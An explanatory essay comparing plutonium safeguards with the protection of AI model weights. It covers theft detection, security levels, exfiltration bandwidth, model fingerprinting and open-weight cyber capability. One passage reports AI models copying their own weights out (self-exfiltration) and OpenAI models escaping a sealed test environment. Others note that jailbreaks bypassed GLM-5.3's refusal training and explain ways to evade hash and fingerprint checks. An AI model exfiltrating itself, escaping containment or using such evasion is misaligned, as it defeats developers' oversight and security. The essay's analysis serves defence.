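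The plant's accountants compared the nuclear material that arrived in each batch of fuel with the amount the plant recovered. According to Nuclear Engineering International, which reported on the company's inquiry, the difference was normally within 0.45%. An early figure for the first affected batch was 0.59%, which alarmed nobody. On 17 March 2005, the figure for the second batch was 3%. Staff had it checked independently, attributed it to an error in the complicated calculations, and kept the plant running. In mid-April, the final figures for the first and third batches were 3.9% and 9%. Managers then ordered a camera inspection, which found the liquid. Staff told the inquiry that they had not thought a leak of that size possible.

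The accounts did reveal the leak, which a level gauge with a stuck float had failed to show. But detection took at least eight months, far longer than any of the IAEA's detection goals for plutonium. According to Livens and Bodel, this was partly because the accounts could take more than a month to prepare after a batch was finished. Euratom's inspectors, who had access to the operator's records, did not raise the alarm either. The case is weaker evidence about the risk of theft than the quantity suggests, because the plutonium was still mixed with intensely radioactive waste and a thief could hardly have carried it off.

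### Why copying defeats the method

Because mass is conserved, missing plutonium has to be somewhere, and at Tokai and Sellafield people eventually found most or all of it. For the same reason, every theft creates a deficit at the plant, even when the instruments are too coarse to detect it.

A stocktake of model weights would not reveal theft by copying, because copying leaves the original in place. Suppose a developer starts the year with one master copy of a model's weights, receives none, ships none and ends the year with one. The amount unaccounted for is zero, even if an employee copied the file onto a portable drive in March. The developer can avoid the measurement errors that occur at a reprocessing plant by checking every one of the file's trillions of bits, but the check would reveal only whether someone had deleted or altered the file.

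Counting the copies in use doesn't help either. A company that runs a model on 400 servers, each holding the whole file in memory, has 400 copies, and the number changes whenever engineers start or stop a server. If an inspector counted 400 in the morning and 380 in the evening, the drop would most likely mean that fewer customers were online.

Weights also have no sensible equivalent of the significant quantity. Sixteen kilograms of plutonium might make two bombs where eight would make one. With weights, one complete copy is enough, and stealing a second adds nothing because the thief could duplicate the first in a few hours. Less than one copy is usually of little use, since a model with half its layers missing produces mostly nonsense. A thief could still collect the file in pieces. Removing Kimi K3's 1,561 GB of weights over a year would mean taking a little over 4 GB a day. A year-end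 balance would not reveal this, but monitoring of outgoing data might, as a camera might catch someone carrying plutonium out.

The difference also matters for undeclared sites. Lyman cites the IAEA's head of safeguards, who conceded that the agency could not be sure of finding every undeclared nuclear activity. Still, secret plutonium must come either from a declared stock, where it leaves a deficit, or from a secret reactor and reprocessing plant, which are large and hard to run without leaving a trace. A secret set of weights may come from a large training run in a data centre, but it may also be a copy on a disk.

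### What a register of weights could record

A register could still help check what honest developers say about their own models. Its simplest entry would be a hash, a short string that a program computes from the contents of a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size, and two different files will practically never produce the same hash. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash, so a developer could give it to an inspector without handing over the model.

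With the hash, the inspector could later confirm that a data centre was running the registered model and that nobody had tampered with the file. Police could also use the hash to identify an exact copy on a seized disk. But a thief can change one weight by a tiny amount, which gives the file a completely different hash without noticeably affecting the model. Encrypting the file also changes the hash, and without the key an inspector couldn't tell the encrypted file from random data.

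The register could also list the sites where each model is allowed to be stored. Inspectors could then check those sites for models that should not be there. Some treaty proposals would limit the most capable models to a small number of sites. The list's usefulness would depend on how well inspectors could find copies stored elsewhere.

Access logs come closer to what inspectors need, because they record when a file is read, and copying a file requires reading it. A log might show that an employee who never works with the weights read all 1,561 GB on a Sunday night. It would be less helpful if the thief used an account that reads the file every day, such as the one that loads it onto servers. Someone with enough control over the computers could also switch the logging off, or copy the weights from a server's memory. Developers can make old entries hard to alter by including in each new entry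 a hash of the one before, so that any later change breaks the chain, but this doesn't help with events that the computer never logged. Someone also has to take an odd entry seriously, which took a month at THORP.

Derived versions would make up much of the register. Developers compress, retrain and merge models, and each version has a new hash. The register would need an entry for each, listing its parent and the changes made. A cooperative company could keep these records. If someone made a version in secret, inspectors would need a way to recognise its parent from the model itself.

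### Recognising a model's descendants

The most reliable methods compare the weights directly. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they learned from the same text. Retraining a model usually changes each weight only slightly. An investigator can take a table of a million weights from each model and calculate the correlation, which is 1 for identical tables and about 0 for unrelated ones. Chance would typically produce a correlation of around 0.001. A lightly retrained or compressed copy would usually have a correlation close to 1, and even 0.05 would be very hard to explain by coincidence.

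The holder can disguise the copy by shuffling the units in a layer and rearranging their connections to match. The units have no natural order, so the model's answers stay the same, but a simple correlation would drop to about zero. An investigator can match up the units again or compare properties that shuffling does not affect, such as the spread of values in each layer. Other disguises require different corrections, and long retraining gradually weakens the evidence. All these comparisons require the suspect's file, so they suit published models.

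If a model is available only through a website, investigators can examine only its answers. A developer can prepare by training its model to give an odd, fixed reply to a secret prompt, and can later try that prompt on suspect services. The trained reply may survive some retraining, but a thief who expects one can retrain the model further or block strange replies.

Investigators can also look for shared quirks. In 2024, students at Stanford withdrew their model Llama3-V after the Chinese developers of an open-weight model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, accused them of copying it. Both models could read ancient characters on bamboo strips, which the Chinese team had taught its model using images it labelled itself and never published, and both made the same mistakes. Few cases offer evidence this good. Models often resemble each other because they learned from the same web pages. A model trained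 on another's answers, a process called distillation, can also pick up its habits without containing any of its weights.

Any such test involves the same trade-off between false alarms and missed detections as the plutonium balance. If it wrongly flagged one unrelated model in a thousand, a search of a million public models would produce about a thousand false accusations, so investigators would need a strict threshold and would miss some real copies. They can also test only the models they can access. If a government stole a model and ran it on its own closed network, investigators would have no file to compare and no service to query.

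## How well is each stock guarded, and would a theft be noticed?

A stocktake won't reveal that a file has been copied, so a developer has to prevent the copying or catch it while it is happening. Owners of plutonium can check their stock against their records afterwards, but they still put most of their effort into keeping thieves out.

### Guards, vaults and radiation detectors

The IAEA sorts nuclear material into three categories of protection. For unirradiated plutonium, they depend on the quantity:

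| Category | Unirradiated plutonium |
|---|---|
| I (strictest) | 2 kg or more |
| II | more than 500 g, less than 2 kg |
| III | more than 15 g, up to 500 g |

Category I starts at a quarter of a significant quantity, which leaves a margin in case a thief combines material from several places. Used power-reactor fuel falls into Category II no matter how much plutonium it contains, because its radiation makes it hard to steal.

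The IAEA recommends that owners keep Category I material in a strongroom, within an inner area of a fenced and guarded site. Nobody should be alone with the material. Guards search people and vehicles on the way out and practise against mock attackers, and staff watch the alarms day and night. Armed police protect Britain's stock at Sellafield. When 331 kg of plutonium went by sea from Japan to the United States in 2016, the two ships on the voyage carried naval guns.

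Each government sets a "design basis threat", the kind of attack its nuclear sites must withstand. This might be an armed gang of a certain size with help from an employee. It does not normally include a foreign army, which the country's armed forces are expected to deal with.

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, turns some of this into law. It first dealt mainly with international transport, and an amendment in force since 2016 extends it to storage and use within a country. Governments that join must make the theft of nuclear material a crime and help each other recover what is stolen. The convention applies only to civil material. IAEA inspectors check the accounts of many plutonium stores, but the convention gives them no power to inspect how the stores are guarded, and the agency sends experts to review a country's protection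 only if the government invites them.

Radiation makes plutonium detectable on the move, at least at close range. A gram of plutonium-240 emits about 1,000 neutrons a second, and 1 kg of weapons-grade plutonium contains about 60 g of it:

- The kilogram emits about 60 × 1,000 = 60,000 neutrons a second.
- Two metres away, they spread over a sphere of about 50 square metres, so some 1,200 cross each square metre every second. The natural background is roughly 100.
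- Twenty metres away, the figure falls to about 12, which is hard to tell from the background.

Reactor-grade plutonium contains about four times as much plutonium-240 as weapons-grade plutonium, so it is easier to detect. Radiation detectors work well at plant exits, airports and border crossings, but not for searching a city. A portable drive holding a stolen model emits nothing unusual.

### What thieves have taken

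The largest publicly confirmed seizure of separated plutonium took place at Munich airport on 10 August 1994. Police opened a suitcase that had arrived on a flight from Moscow and found about 560 g of mixed uranium and plutonium oxide, of which 363 g was plutonium. That is less than 5% of a significant quantity and would fall into Category III. German agents had posed as buyers, and a parliamentary inquiry later examined whether their offer of money had prompted the smuggling. Russia denied that the material was Russian, and no plant reported a loss.

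Governments voluntarily report incidents to the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database. By the end of 2024 it listed 4,390 incidents since 1993, of which 353 were confirmed or likely cases of trafficking or malicious use. Governments reported 147 incidents for 2024, including three in that category. Most entries involve radioactive sources from hospitals and industry, or contaminated scrap, and very few involve plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

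No theft of a bomb's worth of plutonium has become public. That is a good record for a material that dozens of sites have handled for eighty years, but official records can include only thefts that someone noticed and a government chose to report. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian institute in Podolsk, took about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in small amounts over several months without the institute noticing. Police caught him by chance while arresting some of his acquaintances over a different theft.

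Guards can fail too. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, reached the wall of the main American store of highly enriched uranium, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, before anyone stopped them. They could not have got through the wall, but a trained and armed group would have had a head start on the guards.

### RAND's five levels

No treaty sets rules for guarding model weights. The nearest thing to a common standard comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation, which published a five-step scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

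| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
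| SL5 | The most capable states, giving the theft top priority | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

For SL5, RAND claims only that a developer could plausibly stop most such attacks.

The sums in the right-hand column help explain why a government might try to steal a model. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. A $10 million operation would have been a cheap way to get either model, and today's models cost far more to develop.

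The nuclear categories are based on the material, so weighing it is enough to check which one applies. An SL rating is a judgement that a certain kind of attack would fail. RAND built its scale on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The experts sometimes disagreed sharply, and RAND's scores for what each attacker can do are rounded averages of their opinions. A difference of one level is probably meaningful, but we learn little from a claim that a company is "almost" at a level.

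Few losses of model weights are publicly known. RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time was permanently leaked. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of Mistral's models. In both cases the leaker probably had legitimate access to the file, and the company found out because the leaker published it, which a thief who wanted the model for private use would have no reason to do.

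### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at SL3 or just below it. The rating applies to the companies as a whole, not to particular models (EconoTimes, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, 2026).

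*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". The article adds that US officials had recently revealed that both companies had developed software that can break some encryption standards, a capability that a foreign intelligence service would badly want.

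Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its systems, which is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, since telling SL3 from "just below" requires a close look. The objection does little to weaken the broader finding, because Anthropic had conceded the main point four months earlier.

According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the company designed its current protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic concedes that they are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, or governments that can combine several software flaws nobody else knows about. It adds that no other frontier developer can stop such attackers either. A security blogger goes through the report's 186 pages in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

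According to ai.rud.is, the August report also gives three reasons the problem is getting harder. Developers keep adding data centres run by different companies, some with weaker security than others. Attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. Each new customer check and filter Anthropic adds also makes the hosted model harder to misuse, which makes the weights more worth stealing.

Some of the ten controls Anthropic lists resemble those at a plutonium store. Two people must approve any access to the weights, much as nobody may be alone in the vault. Staff need a physical security key to log in and may use only registered devices. The public version of the report blacks out caveats on six of the ten controls without showing which six, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls work. Nuclear sites normally keep their weak points secret too, but a government regulator sees their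 full plans.

An AI model could steal its own weights, a threat with no equivalent at a plutonium store. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out and runs without permission, as a danger. Anthropic then judged the overall risk of sabotage by its models to be very low, but by the end of August it was more worried. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names models hacking their way out of the company's systems as a risk it must now deal with, and mentions that OpenAI's models had escaped from a sealed test environment through an unknown flaw. Neither company reported that a model had taken its own weights, but developers now have to guard against an insider that works around the clock and writes very good code.

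### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

A file's size gives the defender some help. RAND notes that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. A file of 1,000 GB is 8 × 10¹² bits, and dividing this by the speed of the connection gives the time needed to send it:

| Outgoing speed | Time to send 1,000 GB |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
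| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

At the speeds common in data centres, a thief could finish copying a model's weights before anyone had read the first alert. But the copying would take more than a week at 10 megabits per second, which gives the security team that long to notice a steady stream of data going somewhere it shouldn't.

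A developer can set a low limit on outgoing traffic because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. Suppose one server writes 10,000 tokens a second in total for its users. At about four bytes per token, that is 40,000 bytes, or 0.32 megabits, a second. The developer could cap the server's outgoing traffic at ten times this rate without customers noticing, and sending a one-terabyte file of weights would still take 29 days. But 400 servers sending at the capped rate could together send a terabyte in under two hours, so the developer must also monitor their combined traffic. Services that produce images or video need higher limits, which give less protection.

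Anthropic limits outgoing bandwidth, and in the changes it described in August it set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Engineers must open specific routes for legitimate uses. One of these uses complicates this control, because the company itself must send the full weights to every new data centre that will run the model.

Network limits don't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. A data centre needs locked rooms, searches and trustworthy staff to prevent that, and here it can copy the nuclear industry fairly directly.

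### Using a model without taking it

Using a hosted AI model without permission is very different from having its weights, though news reports sometimes describe any unauthorised use as theft. In April 2026, for example, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key, a kind of password for programs, that gave them access to several models. These included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release because of its hacking ability.

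ai.rud.is reports that the contractors could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the gap the same day. They had not reached any weights or customer data.

Cutting off access worked because the model was still running on servers that Anthropic controlled. If the contractors had copied the weights, the same 90-minute response would not have stopped them from running the copy elsewhere. With hosted access, they could only send the model requests and keep its answers, though someone with enough answers could use them to train another model through distillation.

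A developer that hosts its model can see misuse only if its monitoring works. ai.rud.is describes a second lapse, in which Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology stayed switched off for staff at outside companies from May 2025 to April 2026. Some 50,000 people exchanged about 133 million messages with the models in that time. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Because the conversations had taken place on its own servers, Anthropic could later search the ones it still had, and it found no worrying misuse.

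Hosted access to a model is like buying electricity from a nuclear reactor. A customer who avoids paying gets free electricity but no plutonium.

### Idle vaults and busy servers

Plutonium is easier to guard than model weights partly because so few people need it. Britain's civil stock sits in sealed cans at Sellafield, and no British reactor uses it as fuel. Storage costs the taxpayer tens of millions of pounds a year, but keeping the vault shut loses no sales, so the operator can make access as slow and inconvenient as it likes.

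France uses its plutonium for fuel, so lorries carry plutonium oxide most of the length of the country, from the reprocessing plant at La Hague on the Channel coast to the fuel factory at Marcoule in the south. In February 2003 Greenpeace activists stopped one of these lorries in Chalon-sur-Saône. They wanted publicity and took nothing, but they had worked out when and where the lorry would pass. About half of the thefts in the IAEA's database happened during authorised transport.

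A frontier model is in use all the time. It earns money only when it is loaded on servers, and a popular one may be on thousands of them, in buildings that belong to several companies. Locking the model away for a week would leave the 400 servers in the earlier example idle, wasting about $1.1 million in chip rental (3,200 chips at $2 an hour each) before counting lost sales. RAND lists constant online availability among the things that limit how far a developer can isolate a model.

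Some of this exposure is avoidable. RAND observes that most uses of a model don't require the freedom to read the full weights. Customers and most employees need only the model's answers, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that accepts requests and returns answers but never releases the file. Researchers who study or modify the weights directly are harder to accommodate, and a developer relies on their work to stay ahead of its rivals.

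### Can a developer keep out a determined state?

In 2024 RAND thought that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that getting there would probably take at least five years and help from national security agencies. For the nearer term, Rosen recommends that the companies cut their systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. None of these steps requires a scientific breakthrough, and governments already run isolated networks for their own secrets.

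Optimists can also point out that the companies have only recently begun trying to improve their security. Anthropic started a company-wide security drive in April 2026, after concluding that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. Assuming each engineer costs $500,000 a year, three months of the group's time cost about $19 million. The delayed products may have cost more, but a company that spends billions on chips can afford this. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are also recruiting people who know how spies work, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA.

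Sceptics' best evidence comes from the CIA. In 2016 an employee took a large collection of the agency's hacking tools, which WikiLeaks began to publish the following year. In an internal review, the agency could only estimate the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure is more data than a dozen large AI models contain. The agency also admitted that it might still not have known about the theft if a foreign state had received the data and kept quiet.

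AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), which appeared on the same day as the Financial Times story, says American officials suspect hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to get into sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* treats the breach as support for the warnings about AI companies. The breach does suggest that a young company would struggle against the same attackers. But an agency's network has to let thousands of people exchange documents, and a single page may be worth stealing. Someone stealing a model has to move nearly all of a very large file, so a developer can defend it in ways that wouldn't work for an agency's documents.

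States have long been better at stealing nuclear information than nuclear material. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and American investigators did not identify him as the source until 1949. The Soviet Union still needed reactors and a reprocessing plant to make the plutonium, and it tested its first bomb in August 1949. Model weights are information, so a government that steals them gets the equivalent of the plutonium by the methods Fuchs used to pass on the bomb's design.

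Competition is the harder obstacle for the next few levels. Rosen accepts that isolating systems and restricting staff could slow the development of new models. A company that takes these measures alone risks falling behind its competitors, even if they would all prefer to be safer. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A rule that applied to all of them would remove much of this disadvantage, at least among American firms. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise, which companies can't buy.

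SL4 looks attainable for a developer willing to work more slowly, and a government could reasonably require it for the most dangerous models. Nothing today reliably protects weights from a state that makes stealing them its top priority, and the CIA's experience is a reason to doubt anyone who promises such protection soon.

AI developers say they cannot yet stop a foreign government from stealing their model weights. The police who guard the plutonium at Sellafield could not hold off a foreign army either, but a government that sent one would be openly starting a war, so plutonium guards can mostly leave that threat to diplomats and soldiers. Developers have to stop state attackers themselves, because a government that copies a model can deny it, and the victim may never discover the theft.

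## Does the danger fade with time, and can the stock be destroyed or recalled?

How much an unnoticed theft matters depends partly on how long the stolen thing stays dangerous. Plutonium made in the 1950s would still work in a bomb today. A language model from 2019 would still run, but hardly anyone would bother to steal one, because far better models are free.

### What thirty years do to a kilogram of plutonium

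A half-life is the time in which half of a radioactive isotope decays, so the share left after a given number of years is:

share left = (1/2)^(years ÷ half-life)

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and after 30 years 99.9% of it is left. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of only 14.3 years. Thirty years is 2.1 of its half-lives, which leaves 23%. The rest has turned into americium-241. For a kilogram of fairly typical power-reactor plutonium, the change looks like this:

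| Isotope | Half-life | When separated | 30 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium-238 | 88 years | 20 g | 16 g |
| Plutonium-239 | 24,000 years | 580 g | 579.5 g |
| Plutonium-240 | 6,600 years | 240 g | 239 g |
| Plutonium-241 | 14.3 years | 110 g | 26 g |
| Plutonium-242 | 375,000 years | 50 g | 50 g |
| Americium-241 | 432 years | none | 82 g |

The can now holds about 910 g of plutonium and has lost 12% of its fissile isotopes (plutonium-239 and plutonium-241), so a bomb-maker would need slightly more plutonium. The americium emits gamma rays that pass through a glove, and the heat from the can has risen from about 14 watts to 21. Fuel factories limit how much americium they accept, to protect their workers, so an old civil stock is harder to use as fuel.

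The americium would be only a nuisance to a state that wanted a bomb. Its chemists could remove it, which is much easier than reprocessing because there are no fission products to deal with. By then most of the plutonium-241 would have decayed, so little new americium would form, and the purified plutonium would stay easier to handle than a fresh batch. Weapons-grade plutonium contains well under 1% plutonium-241 and changes even less. In 2006 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, judged that the plutonium parts in most American weapon types would last at least a century.

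Used fuel gets easier to steal as it ages because its radiation weakens. Caesium-137, the source of much of the penetrating radiation, has a half-life of 30 years. A tenth of the caesium is left after a century and a thousandth after three centuries, when nearly all the plutonium-239 is still there.

### How quickly free models catch up

Weights have no half-life. Disks fail, but the owner can copy the file exactly to a new one. A model does lose its lead over other models, though, and one way to measure how fast is to count the time until a model that anyone can download performs equally well.

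*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka measured the time from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open-weight model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
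| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

After a release, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, when it was still the best open-weight model. It scored 337 on the index, compared with 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model on sale.

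Other measurements mostly give a somewhat longer lag. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can finish. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months where the test questions are public, but 8 to 10 months where they are private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the shorter estimates probably understate the lag a little.

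In hacking, open-weight models trail closed ones by more than Raschka's three months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, reports that the open-weight model best at hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks. The 7-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

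So a thief who took the best model on sale in December 2026 would be roughly three to seven months ahead of someone who waited for a free equivalent. Stealing an unreleased model would give a longer lead because, as Raschka points out, developers may reach these scores privately before they put a model on sale.

### GLM-5.3 and the end of a head start

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had shared only with selected organisations since April 2026, could build complete cyberattacks without help. In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which anyone could download. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported Anthropic's own tests of it at the end of September. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post by someone who usually argues for running models at home, sets out the scores:

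| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attack on a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Full control of a program, in 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects | 4% | 6% |

On the first test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 12% of the time and Mythos Preview 14%. If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time by chance. The second test is small, but GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero on it, so GLM-5.3 could do something the previous version could not.

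An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

GLM-5.3 had some training to refuse such requests. Fasano and colleagues bypassed this training between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their protections switched on. Vonk estimates that removing the refusals altogether costs about $1,200.

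Anthropic sells closed models and gains if people fear a free rival, so its claim alone would not be conclusive. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government, had tested GLM-5.3 twelve days earlier and also found it the strongest open-weight model at hacking. Anthropic had hoped that its restricted release would give defenders a head start. That head start lasted about four months, and defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

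### Why an outdated model can still do harm

A model goes out of date only relative to newer models. In 2030 GLM-5.3 will be far weaker than the newest models, and a company choosing a programming assistant will ignore it. But it will still be able to do everything it can do now, and the danger to an unprotected computer depends on that absolute capability.

The capability may also grow, because anyone with the weights and enough chips can train the model further, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Better tools also help. An old model that fails at a long task because it loses track of what it has tried might finish the task with a new program that keeps its notes in order.

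Running a model also gets cheaper over time. Suppose an attack costs $1,000 in computing today, and a dollar buys 30% more computing each year. After five years, the same attack costs $1,000 / 1.3⁵, or about $270. New models often bring the price down faster. AISI found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On the tasks that both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. V4-Pro was not a full substitute, because it did much worse in simulated network attacks. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models released a year or less earlier.

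Plutonium does not become much less dangerous as better bombs are developed. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki would destroy a city today just as thoroughly, because cities have not become much harder to destroy since 1945. Computers do become harder to attack, so the danger of an old model depends on how much its targets have improved their defenses.

### Software fixes take days, vaccines take months

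When a software company repairs a flaw, attacks that rely on it stop working on every computer that installs the repair. A model that knew only old flaws would be nearly harmless against up-to-date machines. GLM-5.3 is more dangerous because it can find new flaws, and the repairs give it clues.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this on Firefox, a browser with 200 million users. Its maker, Mozilla, publishes code changes before it sends users the new version. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 these changes and up to 48 hours to find the flaws they fixed and attack the version people were still using. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The whole project cost over $100,000, mostly for building a realistic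 test environment and running trials first. The researchers spent about as much trying to attack Chrome, but failed.

Faster updates would help a lot. Take a simplified case in which a company ships updates every seven days and publishes repairs at random moments in between:

- A repair waits 3.5 days on average before it reaches users.
- An attacker who needs two days to build an attack can then use it for an average of 1.8 days.
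- An attacker who needs 12 hours gets 3 days.
- If the company ships updates daily, the slower attacker gets no time at all and the faster one an average of 3 hours.

In practice, patches may take longer to install, because companies test them first and users put off restarting the browser. But the calculation shows that a defender can reduce the danger from a model that is already public without doing anything to the model. Mozilla did something like this on 27 October, when it fixed a second flaw that the attacks on the newest versions had depended on. GLM-5.3 would have to find another flaw to repeat those attacks.

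Many computers never get security patches. In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a patch in March for the most important flaw the tools exploited, but in May criminals used one of them to spread the WannaCry program, which locked up more than 200,000 computers, including some in British hospitals. A factory controller or hospital scanner may run the same software for fifteen years, and an old model stays nearly as dangerous to those machines as on the day it was released.

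Biological defences improve much more slowly. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and British and American regulators first authorised fully tested vaccines in December. Those eleven months were a record, and making and giving enough doses for the world took much longer. Some defences have weakened. Countries had stopped routine smallpox vaccination by the 1980s, so most people alive today have never been vaccinated against the disease.

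A model that could really help someone make a dangerous virus in 2026 would probably still be able to help in 2036. Governments could make the physical steps harder, for instance by requiring companies to screen DNA orders, but they can't update people's immune systems every week as companies can update software. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks and refused none of the tasks that could also help someone make a weapon. The person asking would still have to do the laboratory work.

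### Making plutonium as hard to reach as used fuel

The only practical way to destroy plutonium is to split its atoms in a reactor, which is slow and incomplete. When an ordinary power reactor burns mixed-oxide fuel, roughly two-thirds of the plutonium remains at the end, because the uranium in the fuel keeps producing more. Most disposal plans therefore try to make plutonium hard to get at.

The US National Academy of Sciences set the usual target for disposing of surplus plutonium in a 1994 study of material from dismantled weapons. Its "spent fuel standard" requires the surplus to become about as hard to obtain and use in a bomb as the plutonium in ordinary used reactor fuel. The academy saw little point in going further, because used fuel already held far more plutonium than the weapons surplus and a thief would go for whichever was easier.

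The academy favoured either making the plutonium into mixed-oxide fuel and running it through existing reactors, or melting it into glass with intensely radioactive waste. Either way, the plutonium would end up in a large, heavy object too radioactive to approach, and anyone who wanted it back would need a reprocessing plant. Until that was done, the academy wanted governments to guard the plutonium as strictly as finished weapons. The radiation fades over a few centuries, while the plutonium hardly decays in that time, so deep burial eventually has to replace the radiation as the barrier.

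Britain decided in January 2025 to immobilise its civil plutonium, having preferred since 2011 to reuse it as fuel. Workers at Sellafield will lock it into a solid such as a ceramic, which the government then intends to bury deep underground. A ceramic without added radioactive waste would lack the intense radiation of used fuel, so it would only partly meet the academy's standard. Ministers do not expect to approve the main building programme until about the end of the decade. A plant that treated four tonnes a year would then need 29 years to treat the current 116.8 tonnes, and the underground store is unlikely to open before the 2050s.

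The United States has changed its plans for disposing of plutonium several times. In 2000 it agreed with Russia that each country would dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. It started building a mixed-oxide fuel factory in South Carolina, but cancelled it in 2018 after spending several billion dollars. The replacement plan was to dilute the plutonium powder with other materials and bury the mixture in a salt formation in New Mexico. Vladimir Putin complained in 2016 that the Americans could dig such material up and extract the plutonium again. That is true in principle, although the effort would be hard to hide.

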